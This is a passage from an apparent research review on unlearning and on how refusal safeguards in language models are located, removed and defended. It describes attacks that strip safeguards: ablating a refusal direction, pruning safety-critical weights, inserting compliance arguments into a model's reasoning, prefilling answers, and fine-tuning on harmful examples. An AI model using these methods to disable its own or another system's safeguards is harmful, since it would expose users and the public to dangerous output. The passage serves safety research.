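| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% |

Editing the components identified by attribution patching completely suppressed the answers in the original format, but most of them returned when the format changed, as one would expect from an edit to the extraction mechanism. The random edit cannot serve as a control here because it failed to unlearn the facts. Editing the whole model gave results fairly close to those of editing the lookup mechanism.

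Probing gave similar results. After edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching, a probe could still read the athlete's original sport from early layers almost perfectly, whereas probes were least accurate after edits to the lookup MLPs. But the researchers had chosen those MLPs because probes became accurate there, so editing them should be especially effective at lowering probe accuracy. In Gemma-2-9B, editing the whole model or random MLPs lowered it about as much. An attack that optimizes extra input at the end of the prompt, without changing the weights, also recovered little in most cases. In Gemma-2-9B, it recovered more than 60% of the true sports after edits guided by output effects, but less than 40% after edits to the lookup MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model.

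### LOCUS

Facts about athletes are a small target compared with a whole field such as biology. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, tried to locate and remove hazardous knowledge in Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini, with WMDP as the test. Their method, LOCUS, begins by pairing each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and in similar wording. It measures how strongly the model favors the correct option over the others, and then searches for the components responsible:

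1. It copies a component's activations from the harmless question into the run on the hazardous one. If the preference for the correct answer falls, the component is necessary.
2. It copies activations in the opposite direction. If the preference rises, the component is sufficient. The component's score is the sum of the two effects.
3. It scores whole layers first, then the attention and MLP blocks in the best layers, then the single matrices in the best blocks, keeping the top fifth each time.
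4. Within the remaining matrices, it multiplies each weight by its gradient and selects the 1% of weights with the largest results.

LOCUS edits the model in two stages. It first finds the directions in which activations on hazardous and harmless questions differ most, excludes the parts shared with general abilities, and removes the rest from the input of each selected matrix. It then trains the selected 1% of weights against the hazardous data for 100 steps, avoiding changes that would affect general ability.

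Das and Roy found that the hazardous knowledge was concentrated but not confined to one place. The highest-scoring 20% of components accounted for 58% of the total measured effect in Qwen3-8B, 51% in Gemma and 47% in Phi. Repeated runs selected somewhat different components, with 65% to 74% of those selected in either of two runs appearing in both.

When used for unlearning, LOCUS lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over the three WMDP subjects from 62.1% to 38.9% and preserved 95.8% of the model's general performance. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered accuracy to 39.8% but preserved only 87.4% of general performance.

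### How quickly the biology score returned

Das and Roy then fine-tuned the unlearned models with LoRA and tracked their accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. They compared LOCUS with three alternatives. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on harmless data to gradient ascent, and the representation-based method changes activations, as RMU does. The last two columns show the recovered fraction, calculated from their figures.

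| Model and original score | Method | 0 steps | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | Recovered at 25 | Recovered at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (64.8%) | Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 85% | 99% |
| | Gradient difference | 40.7% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 64.1% | 73% | 97% |
| | Representation-based | 42.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 59% | 96% |
| | LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 25% | 76% |
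| Gemma-3-4B (60.9%) | Gradient ascent | 38.6% | 50.1% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 60.8% | 86% | 100% |
| | Gradient difference | 41.2% | 47.5% | 54.9% | 58.8% | 60.2% | 70% | 96% |
| | Representation-based | 42.8% | 46.8% | 53.1% | 57.4% | 60.1% | 57% | 96% |
| | LOCUS | 39.0% | 40.8% | 44.2% | 49.8% | 55.2% | 24% | 74% |
| Phi-4-mini (58.6%) | Gradient ascent | 40.5% | 49.2% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 58.4% | 82% | 99% |
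| | Gradient difference | 41.9% | 46.8% | 53.0% | 56.2% | 58.1% | 66% | 97% |
| | Representation-based | 43.1% | 46.1% | 51.8% | 55.1% | 57.9% | 56% | 95% |
| | LOCUS | 39.8% | 41.2% | 43.9% | 48.6% | 53.8% | 22% | 74% |

LOCUS delayed recovery but did not prevent it. After gradient ascent, each model regained about half of its lost accuracy in 10 steps. After LOCUS, the same recovery took about 50 steps, roughly two and a half times as many as after the representation-based method, the most resistant alternative. But by step 100, the LOCUS models had regained about three quarters of their lost accuracy, and their scores were still rising. Qwen3-8B, for example, gained 7.2 percentage points between steps 50 and 100. Das and Roy draw the same conclusion from a separate relearning test, describing recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

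General damage can't explain the delay, because LOCUS preserved more general ability than the methods whose models recovered faster. But the experiment has no reference model that never learned the biology, so it can't show how much of the increase came from surviving knowledge and how much from the attacker's data.

Probe results from the same models are weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. In the original Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the correct answers to biology questions from activations in the later layers more than 76% of the time. After gradient ascent or the representation-based method, its accuracy was still 67% to 68% in the middle layers. After LOCUS, accuracy in the edited part of the network fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Das and Roy interpret this as erasure. Yet fine-tuning soon restored most of the lost accuracy, so either the knowledge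 survived in a form or place that the probe couldn't detect, or the model relearned it quickly.

### Place, loss and size of the update

LOCUS lasted longer in the recovery table, but not necessarily because it edited the right place. It also has a different training objective from the competing methods, and it removes directions from activations before training begins. To isolate the effect of place, Das and Roy would have to run the whole procedure on randomly chosen components and then apply the same attack.

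They applied the same intervention to the located components and to random sets of the same size, and intervening on the located ones generally lowered WMDP accuracy more. They also removed each stage of LOCUS in turn, and removing localization worsened the trade-off between forgetting and general ability the most. But they measured only forgetting or general ability in these experiments, so neither experiment shows how the location of the intervention affects recovery.

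The random comparison may help explain why Lee and colleagues found no such advantage at a planted location. In Das and Roy's experiment, localization helped most when the edit covered few components, and the benefit often shrank as the edit covered more, since a large random set is likely to include some of the important ones. Lee and colleagues edited 10% of the value vectors, which may be enough for unlearning to work almost anywhere. But the two experiments measure edit size in different units, and no one has tested this explanation directly.

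The LOCUS edit is larger than its 1% limit suggests, because the limit applies only to the final training stage. The earlier stage multiplies each selected matrix by a projection, which generally changes nearly all of the matrix's weights. Recovery may therefore be slow partly because LOCUS makes a large change to a few matrices, and not only because it chooses weights precisely.

Guo, Syed and colleagues controlled the size of the edits more carefully. The lookup, causal tracing and random edits could all change the same number of weights, although the edits to all MLPs and to the whole model could change more. But the strength of training differed, because the researchers tuned it separately for lookup, causal tracing and the whole model. In the 64-athlete task on Gemma-7B, the term that teaches the false answer had a weight of 5 for lookup and 0.1 for causal tracing. In Gemma-2-9B, the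 weight was 1 for lookup and 5 for causal tracing, and the learning rate was five times as high for causal tracing as for lookup. In their tuning experiment, this weight had little effect on the standard scores, but they did not check its effect on relearning.

In another experiment, they switched weights off instead of training them, to compare edits of exactly equal size. Lookup was again the most robust on multiple-choice questions, but the results for these models don't include relearning. An earlier version of the research, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (2024), found that automated localization methods achieved unlearning with smaller edits but produced much less robust models. This is consistent with the cheap-undo hypothesis, because if changing a few extraction weights is enough to suppress a fact, a few changes may be enough to restore it. But these edits differ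 in location as well as size, so the result doesn't show which difference made them fragile.

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, kept the objective the same and varied only which layers were updated. They ranked layers by the size of the gradient on the forget set divided by its size on the retain set, and tested the ranking on facts from TOFU in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Before unlearning, the model scored 5.80 for remembering the forgotten facts and 2.90 for usefulness, both on a scale of 0 to 10. After updating four high-ranked layers from the middle and end of the network, the scores were 1.42 and 2.91. Updating the first four layers removed less knowledge and lowered usefulness, with scores of 4.80 and 2.05.

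The two edits covered the same number of layers, so this is good evidence that the location of an edit affects the trade-off. It is weaker evidence for the ranking, because the first few layers may be a poor choice for any fact. Randomly chosen middle and late layers would have been a harder test. *KUDA* (2026) also reports that the choice of layers strongly affects both forgetting and general ability. In its experiments, layers where the MLP had a strong causal effect on the answer worked better than layers where attention did, and deeper layers were not reliably better.

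*TULIP* lets us compare the effects of location and loss. It copied activations from a model trained on facts about fictitious authors into one that was not. Without copied activations, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly. With one copied activation per token, it predicted all of them, so that activation must have carried the missing information. The earliest layer at which copying worked reliably varied widely from token to token, which suggests that no single layer is right for a whole forget set.

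The TULIP method estimates that layer for each token and applies its loss there. The researchers also moved the losses of existing methods to the same layers. They measured forget quality, a p-value that approaches 1 as the unlearned model becomes harder to distinguish from one never trained on the facts.

| Loss | Forget quality in the usual place | Forget quality at the located layers |
|---|---|---|
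| Gradient difference | 0.000000004 | 0.0001 |
| SimNPO | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| RMU | 0.088 | 0.394 |
| NPO | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| TULIP's own loss | | 0.997 |

Every loss worked better at the located layers, but the differences among losses at those layers were larger than most of the gains from moving the losses there. In this test, using the located layers did not make up for an unsuitable loss. These figures come from a single run.

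Both *TULIP* and Ranjan and colleagues tested their methods against rewording and quantization, but not against fine-tuning. Quantization rounds a model's weights to save memory, which can undo small changes. Ranjan and colleagues argue that concentrating an update in a few layers makes each change large enough to survive rounding. Larger changes do tend to survive, though a small change can cross a rounding boundary and a larger one can miss it. Their method held up better than its competitors when they rounded weights to 4 bits. The TULIP method did not hold up. Its forget quality fell from 0.89 to 0.30, and its developers suspect that changing a single direction is too localized an edit to survive such coarse rounding. So a concentrated edit can be more or less durable than a diffuse one, depending on how far it moves the weights and whether it is concentrated by layer or by direction.

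*FIT to Forget* (2026) warns that overly sparse updates leave knowledge open to recovery, and it updates the top quarter of the layers for each request. According to *Distance Is Not Enough*, however, a model's resistance to relearning depends on whether the update changed weights that matter for the forgotten material and spared those that matter for the rest, which cannot be determined from the total distance the weights moved.

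## Refusal and other safeguards: one mechanism or several

Studies of editing and unlearning look for where a model stores knowledge. For refusal, the target is the suppression mechanism, so localization works against the defender. Some researchers have therefore tried to spread safeguards out.

### The refusal direction

The idea that refusal depends on one direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At each layer, they recorded activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They then subtracted one average from the other:

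$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each layer and token position gives a different candidate for r. The researchers kept the one that affected refusal most on a separate set of prompts while changing other behavior least.

A difference of means shows only that activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, which could reflect the prompts' topics. Two interventions test whether the direction causes refusal. Ablation removes the direction from the activations while the model runs. If the model then answers harmful requests, refusal depended on that direction. Addition strengthens the direction on harmless requests. If the model then refuses them, the direction is enough to trigger refusal. The direction passed both tests in all 13 models. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga when the direction was added, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

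However, the effect of ablation varied with the model and its system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). After permanent ablation, Qwen 7B complied with 79% of 159 harmful requests. Llama-2 7B complied with 80% without its default system prompt and 23% with it. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 63% and 4%. A system prompt can therefore preserve some refusal after ablation, but anyone who runs an open model can leave it out. Ablation needs no fine-tuning, so its recovery budget is zero training steps.

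In OLMo-3-7B, many components contribute to this single direction, as they do to the instruction-following direction that Sun and colleagues studied. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured which components produce the refusal signal at the last token before the answer. The strongest attention head accounted for 12% of the measured contribution of all heads, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of the signal.

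### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for refusal in the weights of two Llama-2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion weights. They scored each weight by how much removing it would change the model's error on recorded refusals. Many high-scoring weights also serve general abilities, since a model must understand a request to recognize it as harmful, so the researchers excluded weights that also scored high on ordinary instructions.

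The remaining weights made up about 3% of each model, or roughly 200 million weights in the smaller one. Setting them to zero raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests answered without a typical refusal phrase, from 0% to over 90%, though some of those answers may have been useless or evasive. Average accuracy on six general tests changed little. A second analysis split each weight matrix into a sum of simple components and found that about 2.5% of these were specific to refusal.

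Wei and colleagues suggest that this sparsity could measure how brittle a model's safeguards are. If so, a developer could use location to predict brittleness before release. But they studied two models from one family, so they could not compare models with sparse and less sparse safeguards. They also found that freezing the critical weights gave little protection against fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards without changing those weights.

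### Different refusals, different directions

The harmful instructions in the original experiments all concerned safety, but models also refuse for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

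In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of the eleven had nearly the same effect, raising refusal to at least 92% on harmful requests and at least 93% on harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. Directions from requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it was not human, while safety directions made it mention harm or the law.

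The researchers then removed one direction at a time and counted how many refusals of harmful requests turned into answers. They also tested a direction computed from a mix of prompts from all eleven categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (lowest to highest) | 1% to 74% | 14% to 39% | 0% to 14% |
| From all categories mixed | 87% | 70% | 81% |

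Most single-category directions therefore removed few refusals, but the mixed direction, also a single direction, removed most of them. Mixing the categories probably averages out the differences between them and leaves what they share. Joad and colleagues found further evidence of a shared component using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small core of features recurred across the categories, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few. The eleven directions appear to combine this core with different sets of other features. These results contradict the claim that all refusals have the same direction, but support the claim that removing one direction can disable most refusals.

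Removing a refusal direction can also damage other abilities, and the amount of damage differs between models. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the direction in OLMo-3-7B, the refusal rate fell from 25% to 0%, and the model's moral judgment score changed by only 2 percentage points. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its moral judgment accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions hardly changed it. Refusal evidently overlaps more with other abilities in the Llama model than in OLMo.

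Refusal can also fail without ablation. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the researcher inserted an argument for compliance into that reasoning, the model answered 6 of 10 requests that it had consistently refused, and 5 of 10 in a repeat. When the researcher inserted an argument for refusal, it declined 7 of 7 harmless requests. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that whether this model refuses is not fixed before it starts to reason.

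### Why several directions need not mean redundancy

A safeguard is redundant if it keeps working when one of its parts fails. Refusal may not be redundant even if several directions can each trigger it. Suppose a model refuses when the signals along two directions add up to more than 1, and a harmful request normally produces 0.6 along each. Adding 1.1 along either direction makes the model refuse a harmless request, so each direction can trigger refusal. But removing (ablating) either one leaves 0.6, and the model complies with the harmful request. If a harmful request instead produced 1.2 along each direction, removing one would leave 1.2 and the model would still refuse. Ablation can therefore distinguish these two models, even though both respond the same way to addition.

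Ordinary chat models seem to resemble the first case. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed the difference-of-means direction from four of them and measured how often they gave harmful answers. The rate was between 1% and 2.5% before the removal and rose to 60% in Gemma-2-9B, 67% in Llama-2-7B, 91% in Gemma-2-2B and 92% in Llama-3-8B. If these models had other refusal directions, those did not compensate for the missing one.

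The Gemma-2-9B result is also far above the 14% that the best single-category direction achieved in the same model. The two studies used different prompts and counted success differently, but the gap suggests that an ablation's result depends heavily on how researchers estimate the direction. A weak result may mean that refusal is distributed, or only that the researchers missed the best direction.

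### Stable rank and the first word of a refusal

If refusal is concentrated, something in training must have made it so. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes that one cause is the repetitive wording of refusals, and measures concentration with the stable rank of a matrix:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}$$

The squared Frobenius norm in the numerator is the sum of the squared entries, which equals the sum of the squared singular values. The singular values measure how far the matrix extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the spectral norm in the denominator is the largest of them. A matrix that extends along only one direction has a stable rank of 1, and one that extends equally along ten has a stable rank of 10.

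To apply this to refusal, Labunets built a matrix with one row for each harmful prompt, containing the model's activations on that prompt minus its average activations on harmless ones. The average of the rows is the refusal direction. In OLMo-2-1B, which has about a billion weights, the matrix had a stable rank of about 1 to 3 on sets of 60 prompts, out of a possible 60.

A lemma in the paper connects concentration to the training data. Take N refusals and record the first token of each in a matrix E, with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of its first token and zeros elsewhere. The squared Frobenius norm is N, because the matrix contains N ones. Rows with different first tokens are perpendicular, so each token contributes its own singular value, whose square is the number of refusals that begin with it. The squared spectral norm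 is therefore the count of the most common token, and

$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where c is the count of token k and f is its share of the refusals. If 90 of 100 refusals open with "I", the stable rank is 100/90, or 1.1. If ten openings are equally common, it is 100/10, or 10. Only the most common opening matters. If half the refusals begin with "I" and the other half begin with fifty different words, the stable rank is still only 2.

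The lemma describes the training targets, whose link to activations is less direct. During training, each refusal pushes the final activations toward the output vector of its first token, which the model uses to score that token. If every refusal begins with "I", all the pushes share one component. Labunets conjectures that such pushes help to create the refusal direction. Simulated training steps on OLMo-2-1B partly supported this. At a middle layer, the main direction in which the steps moved activations had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. That is well above the value expected for unrelated directions but far below 1, which would be a perfect match.

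In the most direct test, the same model was fine-tuned to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. In five versions of the test, the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, distributed as evenly as possible. By the lemma, the stable rank of the targets was 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. (With 16 openings, the most common ones appear three times each, and 40/3 is 13.3.) For each version, a single direction was ablated in the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings led to activations with a higher stable rank, and ablation removed fewer refusals.

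This is evidence that developers can make refusal less concentrated by varying its wording, but it comes from only one small model and harmless prompts. The model had already gone through ordinary safety training. The versions needed different numbers of training steps to reach 60%, and the effect of ablation changed during training, so training length may explain part of the difference. The attacker could remove only one direction. Labunets leaves removing several to other research and doubts that varied wording would be a complete defense. The fine-tuning taught the model to refuse, and Labunets does not test whether further fine-tuning would undo refusal more slowly when its openings are varied.

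### Training refusal to survive ablation

Coalson and Hong tried to build redundancy into refusal. They call ordinary safeguards fail-open because the model complies when one part fails, and they want fail-closed safeguards, where the model still refuses. They train the model in ten rounds. In each round, they identify a direction on which the current model's refusal depends, block it along with all the directions from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts while these directions are blocked. The model can't reuse an old mechanism, so it has to learn a new one. A second part of the objective keeps its answers to 4,700 harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

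For comparison, they trained another Llama-3-8B model the same way but blocked only the newest direction in each round, so the model could fall back on earlier ones. They then tested the ten directions found in each model.

| Test on Llama-3-8B | All earlier directions blocked | Only the newest blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that cut compliance with harmless requests below 80% when added | 5 | 5 |
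| Directions that cut it below 10% when added | 3 | 1 |
| Harmful answers before ablation | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers with all ten directions ablated | 1% | 97% |

The two models give similar results in the addition test but completely different results in the ablation test. The comparison model had learned several directions that could trigger refusal, yet it stopped refusing once they were ablated. This is the clearest evidence that the number of refusal directions is a weak indicator of redundancy.

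The 1% figure measures resistance to an attack the model was trained against, because training had blocked those same ten directions. When Coalson and Hong optimized a new direction against the finished model, removing it produced harmful answers to 17% of requests, still far below the 93% in the original Llama model. But two existing defenses that don't deliberately build redundant directions did about as well in this test, at 16% and 13.5%. One trains the model to recover after a harmful beginning, and the other trains it on adversarial changes to its input.

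The model also probably doesn't have ten working refusal directions. The first five were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but the last five were hardly active on either. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds moved refusal into nonlinear mechanisms that their search for directions can't detect. If so, ablation may fail partly because it no longer removes what refusal depends on.

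The method also spread refusal across weights. Using Wei and colleagues' approach, the researchers removed weights that mattered for refusal but not for general ability. Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% before their general accuracy fell by 8%. After fail-closed training, models lost about 19% of their accuracy before reaching that rate. Refusal had become more entangled with general ability, so an attacker who disables it this way gets a less useful model.

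The fail-closed models gave harmful answers 1.6% of the time on average against six kinds of jailbreak that change only the prompt. The best competing defense allowed 2.1%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The results were worse when the attacker supplied the first words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The average over five models fell from 50% to 22%, but the fail-closed Llama-3-8B, which had withstood the ablation of ten directions, still gave harmful answers 84% to 88% of the time.

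The paper does not test an attacker who fine-tunes the model, but one of its results is a reason not to assume that such an attack would be slow. Training LoRA additions amounting to about 5% of the weights installed fail-closed refusal about as well as training all the weights did. A fairly compact change to a model can therefore produce a safeguard that resists ablation, and a compact change might also be enough to reverse it.

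### Several inhibitors for unlearned knowledge

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) did test fine-tuning in a study of unlearning, *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. They start from Deeb and Roger's finding that relearning some forgotten facts brings back others. They suggest that ordinary unlearning adds one shared inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. Fine-tuning on any part of the set would then remove the inhibitor for all of it.

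Layered unlearning is meant to create several inhibitors. It divides the forget set into parts, here called A, B and C, and proceeds in three stages:

1. The model unlearns A while training to retain B and C, which should create an inhibitor for A alone.
2. It unlearns A and B while retaining C, which should add an inhibitor that covers both.
3. It unlearns all three, which should add an inhibitor that covers everything.

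If this account is right, an attacker who makes the model relearn C removes only the third inhibitor, so A and B stay suppressed. Relearning B removes the second and third, so C also returns but A does not. Relearning A removes all three. A part should therefore stay suppressed when the model relearns a later part, but not when it relearns an earlier one.

The results of a toy experiment matched this prediction. A small classifier unlearned two groups of points, A and B, and then relearned one of them. After ordinary unlearning, relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93%, compared with 30% after layered unlearning. Relearning A restored accuracy on B almost completely in both cases (93% and 96%).

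For the main experiment, the researchers split WMDP questions at random into three parts and used Zephyr-7B. They applied RMU and SimNPO to the model, each in its ordinary and layered forms, then fine-tuned it on one part and tested it on the others. The fine-tuning data was either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text on the subject. The table shows the highest accuracy reached during fine-tuning, averaged over the three pairs of parts in each direction. Guessing would score 25%.

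| Method | Questions: later part restores earlier | Questions: earlier part restores later | Text: later restores earlier | Text: earlier restores later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 41% | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Layered RMU | 30% | 47% | 41% | 52% |
| SimNPO | 51% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Layered SimNPO | 43% | 41% | 45% | 39% |

With RMU, layering gave the predicted one-way protection. Accuracy on earlier parts was 11 percentage points lower after the attack with questions. In the best case, the model relearned C and scored 26% on questions from A, about the same as guessing. In the other direction, layering made recovery slightly worse. With SimNPO, layering helped in both directions, by 8 to 10 points, which the account of nested inhibitors doesn't predict as clearly.

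Fine-tuning on ordinary text was a stronger attack on layered RMU. The score rose from 26% to 36%, and the average advantage over RMU on earlier parts shrank from 11 points to about 7. The inhibitors may be tied partly to the questions' format.

The evidence that layering creates separate inhibitors is indirect, because the researchers inferred them from the pattern of relearning and did not locate them in Zephyr. They swapped components between models in a one-layer toy transformer and found that the attention weights accounted for most of the resistance, but that is weak evidence about a model with 7 billion weights. The pattern might instead reflect unequal amounts of unlearning, since the model unlearns A in all three stages and C only in the last, and Hu and colleagues found that longer unlearning makes relearning less successful. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues state that ordinary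 unlearning doesn't find the same solutions however long it trains, which counts against this explanation.

A real attacker would also be unlikely to have data related only to the last part. The parts are random samples of the same subjects, so anyone who gathers material on those subjects will probably cover some of A, which the researchers say removes every inhibitor. More parts would make the attacker's task harder, but the model would have to learn to tell every pair of parts apart, and the number of pairs rises from 3 with three parts to 45 with ten.

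### What a spread-out safeguard protects against

A redundant safeguard can survive ablation, because ablation removes only directions chosen in advance and any mechanism outside them continues to work. Fine-tuning doesn't require the attacker to choose directions, because each step follows a gradient that includes a contribution from every mechanism that still makes the model refuse the training examples. If five directions can each trigger refusal, training can weaken all five together, even if the attacker doesn't know they exist. The Fisher argument suggests that this could take longer than weakening one direction if total sensitivity is the same, but redundancy alone doesn't guarantee it.

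The layered unlearning results fit this description. An inhibitor survived when the attack data put little training pressure on it. For example, training on C left the inhibitor for A in place. But this protection disappeared when the data involved every inhibitor. Spreading out a safeguard therefore helps mainly against attacks that reach only part of it, such as removing one known direction or relearning a narrow set of facts.

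| Study | What it spread out | Tested against ablation | Tested against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labunets | First words of refusals | Yes, one direction | No |
| Coalson and Hong | Directions that trigger refusal | Yes, up to ten directions | No |
| Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues | Inhibitors of unlearned knowledge | No | Yes |

None of the three tested both attacks on the same large model, so they don't show whether resistance to ablation carries over to fine-tuning. The two Llama-3-8B models trained by Coalson and Hong would suit this test. Both initially give no harmful answers to plain requests, and their training was almost the same, but only one has redundant refusal. Researchers could fine-tune both on the same data and compare how many steps each takes to reach a given rate of harmful answers. The cheap-undo hypothesis predicts that the redundant model would take longer.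 If it took about the same number of steps, its resistance to ablation would be a poor guide to how long its refusal lasts under fine-tuning.

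## Fine-tuning against defenses built on a located region

A developer could find the part of the network that carries refusal and keep fine-tuning from changing it, instead of spreading refusal out. This defense is available only to a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, as a service for customers who supply the data, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can train any of them. It is still a direct test of whether knowing where a suppression mechanism is helps to protect it.

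### Freezing the safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, traced the ability to tell malicious questions from normal ones to a few neighboring layers in the middle of a model. They found the group's boundaries by scaling the weights of candidate layers and checking how this changed the model's tendency to refuse harmless questions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the group runs from layer 6 to layer 12 of 32, counting from 0. Their defense, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), freezes these layers and trains the rest. The conference version, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), reports that SPPFT preserved much more of the model's safety than full fine-tuning, with similar performance and less computation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific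 Neuron*, proposed a similar defense that works on single neurons and separates those responsible for safety from those that serve general abilities.

Li, Yao and colleagues tested SPPFT on ordinary instruction data and on backdoor data that was not itself malicious. A model trained on such data loses refusal as a side effect of learning something else, so blocking the route by which this happens may be enough to prevent it. Training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers is a harder test, because it pushes every unfrozen weight toward compliance. Earlier, Wei and colleagues had little success freezing individual weights.

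### Finding the depth at which refusal returns

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six safety-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families. They trained each model with LoRA on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, three times per setting, and then gave it harmful requests from a different dataset. They counted a response as a refusal if it was coherent and contained a typical refusal phrase. After training on 100 examples, models that had refused more than 90% of the requests refused at most 6%.

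The attacked models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe trained on the original models' activations ranked harmful requests higher in the attacked models too, with scores from 0.75 to 0.995 (0.5 is chance). This is weak evidence about refusal, because base models without safety training separated the two kinds of request almost as well.

To find where the attack had done its damage, the researchers used a form of patching:

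1. They ran the original model and the attacked model on the same text.
2. At one layer, they replaced all of the attacked model's activations with the original's, both for the prompt and for each new token of the answer.
3. They let the attacked model's remaining layers finish the computation and recorded whether it refused.
4. They repeated this at other layers.

A patch at a given layer cancels the effect of every weight change up to that layer and leaves later changes in place. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching at layer 12 restored refusal to at most 5%, at layer 15 to between 77% and 91%, and at layer 18 to at least 90%. Lee, Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer at which a patch restores at least half of the refusal that a patch at the last layer restores. It was layer 15 in all three Llama runs. Activations copied from a harmless prompt restored almost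 no refusal, so the patch had to contain information about the request.

Patching in the original activations halfway up the model is more informative than patching them in at the final layer, as Guo, Chen and colleagues did. The attack had also changed the upper half, but the model still refused when those layers received the original activations. The changes that stopped it from refusing therefore seemed to be in the lower half, so freezing those layers looked like a promising defense.

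### Freezing up to that depth

Lee, Lee and colleagues repeated the attack with all layers up to about the transition depth frozen. This was 18 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, slightly more than needed according to the patching results. Freezing more than half of a model might weaken an attack regardless of which layers are frozen, so they also ran a control that froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. The table shows results for 100 harmful examples. The last three columns give the share of responses that Llama-Guard, a separate safety classifier, rated unsafe.

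| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before attack | Refusal after attack, layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, located layers frozen | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
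| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing the located layers did not preserve refusal in any of the models. The attacker didn't need a special technique, since ordinary training can change the weights that aren't frozen. Training all the unfrozen weights of the Llama model instead of LoRA adapters gave the same result.

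They also tested the safety layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had reported for four other models. With these layers frozen, training on 100 harmful examples reduced refusal from at least 93% to between 0% and 19%. Freezing an equally wide group of higher layers preserved refusal about as well. This shows that the original results don't extend to harmful data, but it doesn't contradict them, because they came from milder data.

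### What freezing still protects

Refusal fell to nearly zero, but Llama-Guard flagged fewer responses as unsafe in all six models when the located layers were frozen. The control showed almost none of this benefit, except in Qwen. In OLMo-2-13B, freezing the located layers reduced unsafe responses from about 90% to between 23% and 63%, even after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

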